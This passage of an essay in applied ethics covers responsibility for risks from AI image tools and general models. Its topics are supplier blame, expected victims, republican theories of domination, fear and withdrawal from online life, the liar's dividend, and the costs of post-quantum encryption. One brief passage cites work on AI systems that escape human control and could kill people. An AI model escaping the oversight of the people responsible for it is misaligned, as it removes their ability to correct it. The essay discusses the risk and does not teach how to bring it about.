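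If this is right, the misuser's choice doesn't by itself clear the supplier. The man who mentioned the weather presumably seems so innocent because he couldn't have expected anyone to get shot. If he had known that the listener was armed and would shoot at the next remark about the heat, we would blame him, even though the listener's choice would be just as free. The supplier of an image tool may not know which users will misuse it, but can often foresee that some will.

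Foreseeable misuse can't be enough to make supplying a tool wrong, however, since car makers know that some of their customers will drive drunk. The supplier's aims may also matter. McCarthy compares taking a Sunday drive that gives a bystander a one-in-a-million chance of death with playing Russian roulette on him using a million-chamber gun. The risk and the pleasure are the same, but many people think only the game is wrong. McCarthy suggests they are responding to the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. On this view, a "nudify" app is harder to justify than a general image tool that creates the same risk, because the app's maker intends the harm.

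For suppliers who intend no harm, how easily they could prevent it is probably more important. If a filter would stop most misuse and leave nearly all legitimate uses intact, the tool's overall usefulness doesn't justify omitting the filter. The developer has to show that the extra benefit of having no filter justifies the extra risk. This benefit is sometimes real, since filters also block innocent requests. The filter may also prevent little harm if misusers can easily switch to another tool, though every supplier could give that excuse.

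The provider's responsibility doesn't reduce the misuser's, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that the two must divide. Douglas and colleagues (2025) hold in *Ethical Risk for AI* that whoever makes the decisions about an AI system is ethically responsible for the risks those decisions impose on the people affected.

### Ten million users

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten million people use a tool, one in every million users misuses it, and each misuser has one victim. Any particular user is almost certainly harmless, but the supplier should expect 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 victims. If users act independently, the chance that nobody misuses the tool is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. A supplier who knew these figures and ended up with no victims would have been far luckier than Shooter, who had a five-in-six chance of not firing.

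A supplier who thought about one user at a time might never notice a problem, because each new user adds only a one-in-a-million chance of a victim. But the supplier makes a single decision about whether to offer the tool to the public. Thomson similarly says that one log on the highway creates little risk for anyone, but that the risk increases dramatically if the law allows people in general to dump debris there. A company that opens a tool to ten million people seems more like a town deciding whether to allow dumping than like a man with one log.

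If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of using a tool to harm someone, releasing it to ten million people would lead to ten expected victims. This doesn't show that the release is wrong. If the tool is worth more to each user than a millionth of the harm to a victim, its total value to the ten million users exceeds the total harm to the ten victims. Someone who weighs totals should therefore reach the same verdict on a single user as on the whole release. The number of users matters more for deciding which precautions are worthwhile. If a filter costs $1 million to build and prevents half the misuse, it would cost $200 billion per victim spared with ten users and $200,000 with ten million.

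The contractualist tests can give different answers here. Suppose 100 million people are equally likely to be among the ten victims. Each person's risk is then one in ten million. On the ex ante test, this gives each person a tiny complaint, which a modest benefit to each user might outweigh. The ex post test compares what the worst-off victim suffers with what any one user would lose without the tool. If the tool is mainly for amusement, the victim's complaint is clearly stronger.

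Frick's argument from the single child also applies only partly here. Each child could expect to gain from the risky vaccine, but someone who never uses the image tool may bear the risk and get nothing in return. People also aren't equally likely to become victims. A pupil whose classmate has a grudge against her faces a much higher risk than the average person, so the strongest complaint before the release depends on how much we know about such people. Rüger's opaque boxes raise much the same difficulty.

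The ten victims may also have a claim to compensation even if the release was permissible. The supplier could pay each of them $1 million by charging every user a dollar. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of risky but beneficial practices should be compensated, which seems a serious gap in their view.

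The example assumes that the supplier knows the rate of misuse. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that nobody will misuse the tool and a 50% chance that two in a million will. The supplier should still expect ten victims on average. Zero misuse would no longer take extraordinary luck, but releasing the tool would be no easier to justify on the evidence available beforehand.

### Developers and the public

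The main worry with the general model is a small chance of an enormous number of victims, rather than a steady number of them. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that the most popular ex ante and ex post views are both wrong about small risks to large numbers of people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Häggström thinks this figure deserves very serious weight but isn't decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by vast harms.

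Häggström is mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control. If such a system kills people, the developer may have no human misuser to blame. The risk also accumulates with each release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If developers instead accepted a 2% chance for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

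Häggström also objects that AI companies take these risks without asking anyone. He compares them unfavourably with a taxi driver who at least asks the passengers before trying to jump an opening drawbridge. But if every person could veto a release, nobody could release anything that affects many people. McCarthy faces the same difficulty with small risks to many people, and holds that one need not seek consent when doing so would be unduly burdensome. Häggström thinks developers should instead need collective consent, given through elections in which voters are well informed and AI risk is central to the campaign.

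He would also make developers show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) places the burden earlier, on those who want to develop artificial general intelligence at all. Who bears this burden matters a great deal when nobody can estimate the probabilities well. A developer that has to show a tool is safe can test its filters, but will find it much harder to show what millions of strangers will choose to do.

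## Does another person's unused power over you make you less free?

Suppose a developer could show that nobody would ever misuse its image tool. A philosopher in the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, could still object that the tool makes people less free by subjecting them to domination. In this tradition, people are dominated when others hold uncontrolled power over them, even if nobody ever uses it.

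### The kindly slaveholder

Republican philosophers often begin with a slave whose master is kind. The master lets him come and go, marry and speak his mind, and never punishes him. It is hard to believe that this slave is free, because he does all these things only with his master's permission, and nothing would protect him if the master's mood changed. Yet he would be free if freedom were just the absence of interference, as many liberals think.

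Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the modern theory, calls the slave's condition domination. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, starts from the definition Pettit gave in 1997. Someone has dominating power over you to the extent that:

1. they have the capacity to interfere;
2. they can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect certain choices that you are in a position to make.

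The capacity to interfere has to be more or less ready for use. A villain who left his gun at home doesn't dominate the people he meets in the park, although he could go back for it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also requires that the person with the power know about it, since someone who has no idea that he could interfere isn't able to. On Pettit's account, someone interferes with you if they remove one of your options, attach a penalty to it, deceive you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these.

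"Arbitrary" here means unchecked rather than unfair. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a man who hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him a drink, she interferes on his terms, so she doesn't dominate him. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs. An employer who could sack you for your political opinions has dominating power over your speech even if he lets you say what you like.

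Someone can dominate you without your knowing it. Pettit thinks that if you found out afterwards, you would recognise that you had been in a bad position at the time. This resembles a pure risk, but the complaint is about what the other person was able to do, not how likely he was to do it.

Whether domination is also a harm depends on what makes a life go well. Lovett and Pettit (2019) say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans usually value freedom from domination for the sake of people's well-being, though some followers of Kant have other reasons. If the usual view is right, the slave is worse off than he would be with no master. The kindly master then harms him on the counterfactual account even without interfering, much as the hidden trap does harm on Oberdiek's account of autonomy.

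### Power and probability

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson (2007), Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that power over you matters only because someone might use it. As Laborde (2024) presents their view in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, we are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. Muggers, enraged spouses, rogue police officers and almost anyone else could attack us, so if the bare possibility made us unfree, nobody would ever have been free. Gerald Gaus made a similar point with the example of a general who can launch a missile whenever he likes. Everyone else is less secure, but it seems odd to say that they are all less free.

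These critics don't have to say that the kindly master's slave is free. Carter and Kramer look at combinations of options. The slave can insult his master or go for a walk tomorrow, but he probably can't do both. The philosopher Goldwater points out that they concede this makes interference with the slave a matter of likelihood. If a master were so mild that he would put up with anything, they would have to say that his slave was hardly less free than anyone else.

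In "Freedom and Probability" (2008), Pettit replied that if unfreedom depended on probability, slaves could free themselves by flattery. Suppose a slave cuts the chance of a beating from 10% to 1% by laughing at his master's jokes. He is safer, but having to laugh looks more like a sign of his unfreedom than a way out of it. Carter and Kramer could answer that the flatterer is still unfree in one respect, because he can't both keep a straight face and be left alone. This is a good answer for most slaves, but it doesn't cover a slave whose master would leave him alone without flattery.

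The disagreement is clearer if we split the chance that someone interferes with you into the chance that he wants to, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a kindly master has a 1% chance of wanting to interfere this year and would then certainly succeed. The chance of interference is 0.01 × 1, or 1%. A free man has an enemy who is 50% likely to want to interfere with him, but the law and a good lock would stop the enemy 98 times out of 100. The chance of interference is then 0.5 × 0.02, which is also 1%.

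If only the overall probability matters, the slave and the free man are equally free in this respect. Republicans also care about probability, but they look at the second factor, which is 100% for the slave and 2% for the free man. Lovett and Pettit say that protecting someone always means making interference less likely however much the other person wants to interfere. They also accept that a kind master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, so the first factor matters too, but they don't think it affects whether the master dominates the slave.

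Pettit also accepts much of the objection for powers that don't exist yet. He thinks power that someone already has over you makes you less free, however unlikely they are to use it, but power they might acquire should worry you only to the extent that they are likely to acquire it. He now distinguishes between it being possible *for* someone to interfere with you and it being possible *that* someone will become able to.

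### Can anyone be free of everyone else?

On the republican view, people need laws against assault and theft so that their neighbours can't interfere with them at will. But a state strong enough to enforce these laws could also use its power against its citizens. Pettit's solution is for the people to control the state by voting and, as a last resort, by protest and revolution.

Simpson argues that this solution defeats itself. If citizens can band together to overthrow a government, they can also band together to attack one person. Only their own decency stops them, and Pettit can't say that decency is enough, because then a kindly master's slave would be free. So either the people are too weak to stop the state from dominating everyone, or they are strong enough to control the state and therefore dominate each individual themselves.

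In one of Simpson's cases, a slave has three benevolent masters. None of them can overpower him alone, but any two could do it together. The slave would still be wise to stay in their favor, which is the sign of domination that Pettit relied on. In another case, a Dalit (a member of the castes once called Untouchable) draws water from a village well. Upper-caste villagers lynched people for this within living memory, but in this case every villager has since sincerely rejected caste. Although the Dalit draws his water without worry, only the villagers' convictions keep them from interfering, so he still seems to be unfree on Pettit's principles.

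Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might band together don't yet have the ability to attack anyone. Suppose a woman jogs through the same park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her together. Random pairs of neighbours don't dominate her, because even two who want to attack her can't do it unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both have the same idea of where and when to meet. It is also risky to ask a neighbour whether he would help attack a jogger.

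The situation is different when people already know they can count on each other. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café full of white people in a southern American state in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white people tells the customer to leave, the others will support the demand. They dominate the customer even if none of them does anything. The Dalit seems better placed than Simpson allows, because after the change of heart, a villager who wanted to attack him could no longer expect any help.

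This reply seems right about the jogger, but it creates a problem in the case of the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that three people could easily find out what the others want, so the slave might have good reason to fear and defer to them before they are able to act together. They say this reason comes from the probability that the masters will become able to interfere, not from an ability the masters already have. If so, people can have reason to flatter those who don't dominate them, and the need for flattery is weaker evidence against the probability view than Pettit's earlier reply suggested.

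The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the general worry about "cheap domination". A theory that finds domination everywhere can't explain why anyone should complain about it. A dangerous tool that anyone can use without accomplices makes this worry worse.

### The mugger in the park

Gädeke considers a lone mugger who points a gun at you in a park at twilight. You are at his mercy, and Pettit says he dominates you. But it is hard to say when the domination began. If it began when he raised the gun, the theory seems to be about interference after all. If having the gun was enough, he also dominated a man sunbathing on the grass who never noticed him. Pettit requires that the mugger know about his power, which limits the domination to people he has seen, but the sunbather may well be one of them.

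Gädeke's solution is that the mugger might not dominate anyone. She thinks domination requires a robust capacity to interfere, which comes from laws, norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others. Under traditional marriage law, a husband dominated his wife because the law made her economically dependent on him and let him use his strength with impunity, not just because he was stronger. A mugger who finds you alone in a park has only an opportunity to interfere, which disappears when you leave.

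The structure doesn't have to be legal. Gädeke imagines a society that outlaws rape but treats a woman's refusal as part of the game of flirting. If she complains, people tell her she led the man on. Any man there can harass women and expect to get away with it, which affects how women can deal with all men, including those who would never harass anyone.

Lovett and Pettit still think that the mugger dominates you, though only contingently, while you are alone with him. They say that people's power to interfere comes from social structures in most circumstances, but they don't make this part of the definition of domination. The two sides agree about the slave and the wife, and presumably about how badly the mugger behaves. Gädeke worries that if we count muggers, we will come to see domination as the occasional acts of individual wrongdoers and overlook how far it pervades a society.

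Laborde takes a middle position. Where the rule of law works, would-be muggers can't expect allies or impunity, so we can ignore them when we ask whether people are free. Slavery is at the other extreme. Some societies fall in between. They officially protect everyone, but prejudice lets some people get away with mistreating others. A man who harasses women there may or may not find friends to help him or a court that lets him off. Laborde calls this contingent domination, using the phrase more narrowly than Lovett and Pettit do, and thinks the women are unfree in proportion to the probability that others will back him. Laborde thus accepts part of the critics' view without making a slave's freedom depend on his master's mood.

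### Power or inferiority?

Niko Kolodny, in a 2023 book, argues that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and caste. He thinks people object to being set beneath another person, not to being exposed to another's will. The superior may have power over you, more power over others than you have, or a higher standing he did nothing to deserve. Being beneath someone is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, limited or easy to escape, or if the two of you are otherwise equals.

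The mugger is an easy case for Kolodny's view, since the encounter is brief and nobody thinks it makes you the mugger's social inferior. The view also avoids Simpson's problem, because a crowd that might form doesn't rank above anyone. But Kolodny thinks only individual people can be your superiors, and that ranking a person below an organisation would be a kind of category mistake.

Pettit answers that domination and inferiority are different complaints, and that slavery involves both. He thinks people in servitude would surely complain first that they are vulnerable to their masters, and only then that they rank below them. He illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. If inferiority were the whole problem, Pettit says, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed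 towards Nora, perhaps even regretting his power. Nora could also solve it by refusing to submit, and would be partly to blame if she didn't.

The first point is persuasive, because Nora would still have good reason to want the law changed. The second seems less fair to Kolodny. By Pettit's own account, Kolodny counts fear or anxiety about how the other person might use his power as a form of submission, and Nora can't decide to stop being anxious.

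### A stranger with an image tool

Before image tools existed, the woman's neighbour could have gained this power over her by learning to fake photographs or paying someone who could. Now that the tool is on his phone, he already has it, and unlike the neighbours in the park, he doesn't need a partner. This is probably the best republican argument that the tool's availability in itself makes people less free.

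However, nearly everyone who has such a tool has never heard of this woman. On Pettit's account they don't dominate her, just as a gunman at the far end of the park doesn't dominate someone he hasn't seen. These strangers may add to her risk, but only people who know of her and know what they could do to her can reduce her freedom in this way.

It is also unclear which of her choices the neighbour could interfere with. If he made the picture secretly and kept it to himself, he would wrong her, but he wouldn't obviously remove any of her options, penalise one or deceive her about one. We could say that he would take away her choice about whether to appear in sexual pictures. The theory fits better if he could use the picture to control her, for example by threatening to send it to her employer unless she drops a complaint. It would also fit if men made such pictures of women who spoke in public,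 because speaking would then carry a penalty.

His power must also be unchecked. If the police would quickly trace the picture to him and a court would punish him, he is more like the free man's enemy than the kindly master. A law that nobody can enforce against anonymous users would change much less.

If all this is true, Pettit can say that the neighbour dominates her, but Gädeke would still ask what social conditions support his power. In a school where boys pass these pictures around, teachers treat them as a joke, and people ask the girl why she posted her photograph, any boy has a lasting power over any girl, which comes from the school as much as from the tool. If everyone at the school would side with the girl, a boy with the same tool would have only the mugger's kind of opportunity.

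Most real places are probably somewhere in between, which makes them cases of Laborde's contingent domination. A boy can make the picture alone, but most of the damage requires an audience, so the girl's freedom depends on how likely he is to find one. Since the frequency of such incidents depends on whom we compare her with, Laborde thinks we should start with what the people at risk have learned from experience and correct it where their evidence is false.

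This doesn't make the scrupulous neighbour blameworthy. If he does dominate the woman, he can't free her just by being good. Pettit says that a complaint about domination need not accuse anyone, and that the right one to address may be a bystander who can put things right, such as the state. In this case it might also be the company that supplies the tool.

### A company with a powerful system

A company that controls a powerful AI system fits the theory more easily. It is an organised agent that can make and carry out plans, knows what it can do, and has lasting power. If people depend on its system for work, money or medical care, it can affect their basic liberties by changing how the system treats them. Its power also rests on contracts, property law and its market position, so it can meet Gädeke's conditions as well as Pettit's. Kolodny would have to put the complaint differently, because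 on his view only the people who run the company could be anyone's superiors.

*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten republican liberty, because they can influence what people think and do without being noticed, and people have little power over the algorithms. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) argues that the companies and agencies that develop and deploy AI systems in areas like healthcare and public administration dominate the people affected. These organizations make the important decisions, it is often impossible to tell how a system reached its result, and the surrounding social structures make it hard for those affected to challenge any of this.

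Her second reason may both support and weaken her argument. If nobody can tell why a system refused a patient treatment, the patient will find it hard to hold anyone to account. But if the developer couldn't predict or control the refusal either, it didn't have the power to refuse treatment at will, which Pettit's definition requires. Opaque systems may leave people subject to something nobody controls, which is bad but isn't quite like having a master. The other two reasons don't have this problem, since a company can decide where to use a system and whether to hear appeals even if it doesn't understand every result.

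Better explanations wouldn't remove the domination. In Maas (2024), *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, a dictator tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better, but they still can't make him serve their interests. Maas sees a similar problem with inviting the public to help design AI systems, because developers can ignore what people tell them. She wants laws that give citizens "participation teeth", meaning a way to force developers to take their views into account.

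Maas's argument is harder to apply to the general model and its small chance of a catastrophic attack. The argument concerns people subject to decisions that a system helps to make, whereas the victims of an attack might never have dealt with the company, and the attacker would be the one interfering with them. Still, the company decides whether the safeguards stay on, and the public depends on that decision. Maas cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of large technology companies to a loaded gun on a table that the wrong person might pick up. Customers who distrust a company can sometimes switch to another, but closing an account would not remove their risk from an attack.

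If the company sincerely promises to keep its safeguards, it is less likely to want to remove them. But if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes, it is in the position of the kindly master. A law that stopped it from removing them would do more for people's freedom, even if the risk of an attack stayed the same. But the state would then have power over the company and its users, and, as Simpson would point out, somebody has to control the state.

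## What does a harmful capability do to people before it is used against them?

Target slept through Shooter's game and never heard about it, so it is hard to say what she lost. But most people have heard of AI image tools. If a woman takes down her holiday photographs because she fears what someone might make from them, she is worse off even on the plain counterfactual account, because she would have left them up if nobody had such a tool. Few philosophers would deny that downstream effects like this are harms, but it is less clear how large they are and how far they should be attributed to the capability.

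### Fear and withdrawal

In a representative survey of 1,380 German women aged 18 to 74, two-thirds said they had changed how they behave online because they worry about digital violence. Among young women, more than three-quarters had cut back online. The women's lobby group Deutscher Frauenrat commissioned the survey and published these figures in September 2026 in *Digitale Gewalt lässt Frauen online verstummen*. *Digitale sexualisierte Gewalt* (Sittenauer, 2026) reports that 67% of the women share fewer pictures and less personal information.

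One in five of these women aged 18 to 39 had already come across a sexual deepfake of herself. If the "young women" in the survey are the same age group, at least 55% of them had cut back without having seen a sexual deepfake of themselves (75% minus 20%). Some of that 55% may have suffered other kinds of abuse, but n-tv's *Frauenrat* (2026) says that women go quieter online even when they have only heard about cases from others.

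The survey asked about digital violence in general, which includes threats and unwanted messages as well as deepfakes. Women had reasons to withdraw before image tools were common. HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (2025) describes a non-representative 2024 survey of 1,114 politically active people in Germany. Almost a quarter of the women had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3% of the men. A woman who gets such threats might well stop posting even if deepfakes did not exist. So the two-thirds figure is probably an upper limit on the share of German women who have cut back because of image tools.

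These are also women's own accounts of their behaviour, which may be inaccurate. A woman who posts less than she did five years ago may remember fear as the reason when she had also lost interest. Researchers could measure the behaviour directly by counting the photographs people post before and after an image tool becomes widely available, and comparing women with men, or countries that got the tool early with countries that got it late. This would still miss girls who were too afraid to open an account.

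It is also unclear how well the fear matches the danger. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey, led by RMIT University, of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. It found that 7% had experienced AI-generated image abuse, including threats to release images, since turning 18. The rate was 3.8% for women and 10.2% for men. The German figure for younger women is about five times the rate for women in this survey, and the ten-country survey mentioned earlier found only 2.2% for both sexes together. The age groups and wording differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

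The women in the RMIT survey reported less abuse than the men but worse effects, including fear for their safety, so fear doesn't depend only on the chance of becoming a victim. Their fear may still be rational, because a woman may expect people to treat her worse than they would treat a man if a picture comes out. Private individuals are at risk as well as celebrities. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that they made up 22.7% of the people whom users of the chatbot Grok targeted with sexualised images in February and March 2026.

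Politicians can hardly take their photographs down. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for deepfake pornography of all 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found material linked to 138 women and nine men. That is one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Shultz points out that a single official portrait is enough to make a fake, so a woman who wants to avoid the danger entirely has to stay out of parliament.

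The audit also found what Shultz calls "gateways", pages that show ordinary pictures and biographical details of members of parliament, with links to "nudify" apps. A visitor can make a fake in a few clicks. A member who finds herself on such a page has more reason to be afraid than a woman who only knows that the apps exist, even if nobody has followed the links yet.

An audit of sitting members leaves out people who decided not to run, and surveys of women already in public life leave out those whom fear has driven away. UN Women surveyed more than 640 women in public-facing roles in 119 countries in late 2025, according to Euronews (2026). City St George's, the London university whose researchers worked on the study, reports that 6% had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images, while 24% had suffered anxiety or depression linked to online violence. Most of that distress must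 therefore have other causes or come from watching what happens to colleagues, and we can't tell which from these figures.

### Recordings and liars

The second effect reaches people who have no fear of appearing in a fake themselves. In 2020 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that recordings support our practice of taking each other's word. Sometimes a recording corrects a false report directly, as when a video contradicts a police officer's account of an arrest. More often, witnesses have a reason to tell the truth because they know somebody may have filmed the event. If everyone comes to think that any recording could be fake, witnesses lose that reason, and the rest of us have less reason to believe them.

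On Rini's account, the possibility of being recorded keeps people honest, and the possibility of deepfakes could stop it from doing so even if nobody makes one. The people harmed would include anyone who needs to be believed, such as a tenant with a genuine video of a landlord's threats.

Recordings may never have done this much on their own. Anyone can type a false letter, yet we still rely on letters when we know where they came from. If we trust recordings mostly because of who supplies them, better fakes should make us more careful about sources without making recordings worthless. This is less reassuring for the tenant, whom nobody has heard of, than for a large newspaper.

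In 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described how a guilty person could exploit doubt about what is real by calling a true recording fake. They called the benefit to the liar the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians, then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

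When participants had only read about the scandal, politicians who falsely called it misinformation got more support than those who stayed silent or apologised, whether they appealed to uncertainty or blamed opponents. When participants had watched a video, appealing to uncertainty won no more support than silence, and blaming opponents helped in only one of the two video studies. The false claims had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal, and generally didn't lower their trust in the media.

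These results make it harder to blame deepfakes. The dividend appeared mainly for written reports, which can be faked without AI. False claims of misinformation worked at least as well as a simple denial, but not clearly better. If a politician can do as well by saying "I never said that", it is hard to see what the existence of deepfakes has added.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that video had become easier to dismiss since then. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Half then read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and half read an apology. Participants rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7, and rated how likely it was that someone had manipulated the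 clip, with 4 meaning undecided.

| | After "it's a deepfake" | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, first politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, second politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Clip seems manipulated, first politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Clip seems manipulated, second politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The politicians clearly did better by lying than by apologising. But apologising more or less meant admitting to being drunk at work, so the gap may show how much the apology hurt them, with little gained from the lie. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent or simply denied being drunk. Lying raised the leadership score by 1.22 points, and Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 of that, about a sixth, came from people thinking the clip was fake. As in most of the earlier experiments, the lie had no effect on trust in the media.

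The experiments provide only weak evidence of a liar's dividend for video. They also test one lie at a time, on people with no stake in it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines the civil war in Sudan, where people care a great deal and actual deepfakes have been rare.

In July 2023, a politician said that AI had generated an embarrassing recording of him, but the recording was genuine. Of 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and only 1.9% expressed belief. Many commenters thought the recording was too good to be AI because it had inside jokes, local slang and voices talking over each other. Such details become weaker evidence that a recording is genuine as AI gets better at imitating them.

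In the other case, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead, and said that any new footage of him was fake. Of the 378 survey respondents who had heard the rumour and since seen a video of him, only 52.6% thought the video was real. The rest distrusted it or weren't sure. This looks like what Rini worried about. But in other versions of the rumour, the videos showed a twin or a humanoid robot, so some people would probably have dismissed them even if deepfakes didn't exist. Mohamed thinks people were mainly rejecting news they didn't like.

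### Paying for protection in advance

The cost of defending against a harmful capability is easier to measure than the fear and distrust it causes, because it often appears in a budget. Much of the encryption that protects websites, bank transfers and messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody is known to have built one, but governments and companies are already switching to "post-quantum" encryption that should resist it. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems.

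Organizations can't wait until a quantum computer can break their encryption before they replace it, because an attacker can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them later. In the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb, x is the number of years that data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break it. If x + y > z, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose a hospital must keep medical records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and has 15 years until the old encryption can be broken. Since 10 + 7 is two more than 15, an attacker who copies records from the last two years of the changeover will be able to read them while they are still supposed to be secret.

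The hospital is worse off for having to pay, just as people in a town with burglars are worse off for having to buy locks. But the hospital can carry on as before, unlike the German women who withdrew. A woman who protects herself by taking down her photographs gives up what she wanted to protect.

These costs have recently become harder to predict, partly because of AI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's findings on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the main post-quantum standards. They include a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to the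 new encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. An organisation that has just paid for the new encryption now has some reason to worry about having to pay again.

In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed that the two matters were unconnected. A bank that speeds up its work because of this warning cannot check the discoveries, so it is relying on the officials' word and would spend the same amount if they were mistaken.

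### Harms that depend on belief

The other downstream effects also depend on belief. A rumour can frighten a school where nobody has an image tool. A Sudanese viewer who dismisses a genuine video because he believes AI could have made it gets the news wrong whether or not AI could have done so. The encryption discoveries presumably caused the public no worry or expense while they were secret, although everyone who relied on the old encryption was in more danger than they thought.

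A harmful capability may still be responsible for people's fear when they know about it. People believe that image tools exist mainly because the tools do exist and others have used them. When that belief is true and the tool's availability produced it, the availability seems to have caused their fear. This shows that availability causes harm, but not that availability is itself a harm.

It is also hard to say which supplier to blame. If one "nudify" app out of fifty shuts down, women will be as afraid as before, so every supplier can say that its own app frightens nobody. The two classmates have the same excuse, since each would have made the picture if the other hadn't. When the harm is fear, it is probably better to consider the suppliers together, because women are afraid of the whole class of tools and have often never heard of a particular one.

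Dangerous capabilities make people less safe as well as afraid, though some people argue against them almost entirely in terms of fear, perhaps because fear is easy to survey. If fear were the only problem with the neighbour's image tool, he could solve it by hiding his phone, and a company could solve it with a false but reassuring advertisement. Most of us would think the company had made things worse, because the woman wants to be safe, and feeling safe is worth little to her if she isn't.

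### Who is responsible when a warning causes the fear?

Most people learn about a capability from someone who is trying to help. Shultz notes that governments now warn parents, schools and sports teams to be careful about posting pictures of children. Such a warning may directly cause a parent who had never thought about deepfakes to worry for a week and delete the team photographs.

Warnings can also increase distrust. Chesney and Citron foresaw that the liar's dividend would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes. Grohmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that awareness of misinformation can make people doubt accurate information too. Mohamed recommends "prebunking" for Sudan, which means showing people examples of disinformation so that they learn to resist it. But she reports the criticism that such training makes people more sceptical in general without making them better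 at telling true from false, so she advises care.

Whether a warning is worth giving depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a boy at a school has an image tool, and that the expected harm to the 500 girls there is 40 units. The head teacher warns them, and half take down their photographs. Each of those 250 girls suffers 0.1 units of harm from worry and lost contact with friends, or 25 units in total. If the warning reduces the expected harm from the tool to 10 units, it prevents 30 units of harm and causes 25, so it is only just worth giving. The total harm is then 35 units, but no incident database would list the 25 caused by the warning. If the boy never had a tool, the warning caused 25 units of harm and prevented none.

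When the warning is true and useful, the supplier seems responsible for much of the 25 units. Even Hart and Honoré would probably agree, because they didn't count an act done out of duty or to escape danger as fully free. The head teacher has a duty to warn, the girls are protecting themselves, and a supplier who puts such a tool on the market can foresee both. It would also be odd if a supplier could shift the blame onto anyone who told the truth about its product.

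The head teacher would be more to blame if the warning were based on a rumour that a phone call could have settled. People who exaggerate a danger because they gain from the alarm, for instance by selling protection against it, are also more to blame. AI companies are often the first to discover what their models can do, and a company that announces a dangerous ability may be both giving a useful warning and advertising its model. If it also chose to build the model, it can hardly claim that it only reported the danger.

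True warnings are harder to judge when people can't do anything about the threat. A member of parliament can't remove her official portrait, so telling her about the gateways may only frighten her. She might still prefer to know, if only to prepare her family or press for a change in the law. Many people would also want to know if they had an untreatable illness. But others would rather not be told, and a government that warns millions of people at once can't ask each of them first.

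## When does the law forbid a threat or a dangerous possession?

A woman who fears what her neighbour could do with an image tool usually can't have him arrested for owning it. Criminal law does cover a good deal of conduct before anyone gets hurt, but some offences reach much further back than others. Shooter's game of Russian roulette is a useful test of them, since Target slept through it and came to no harm. (Whether she could sue him for damages is a separate question.)

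### Making people afraid

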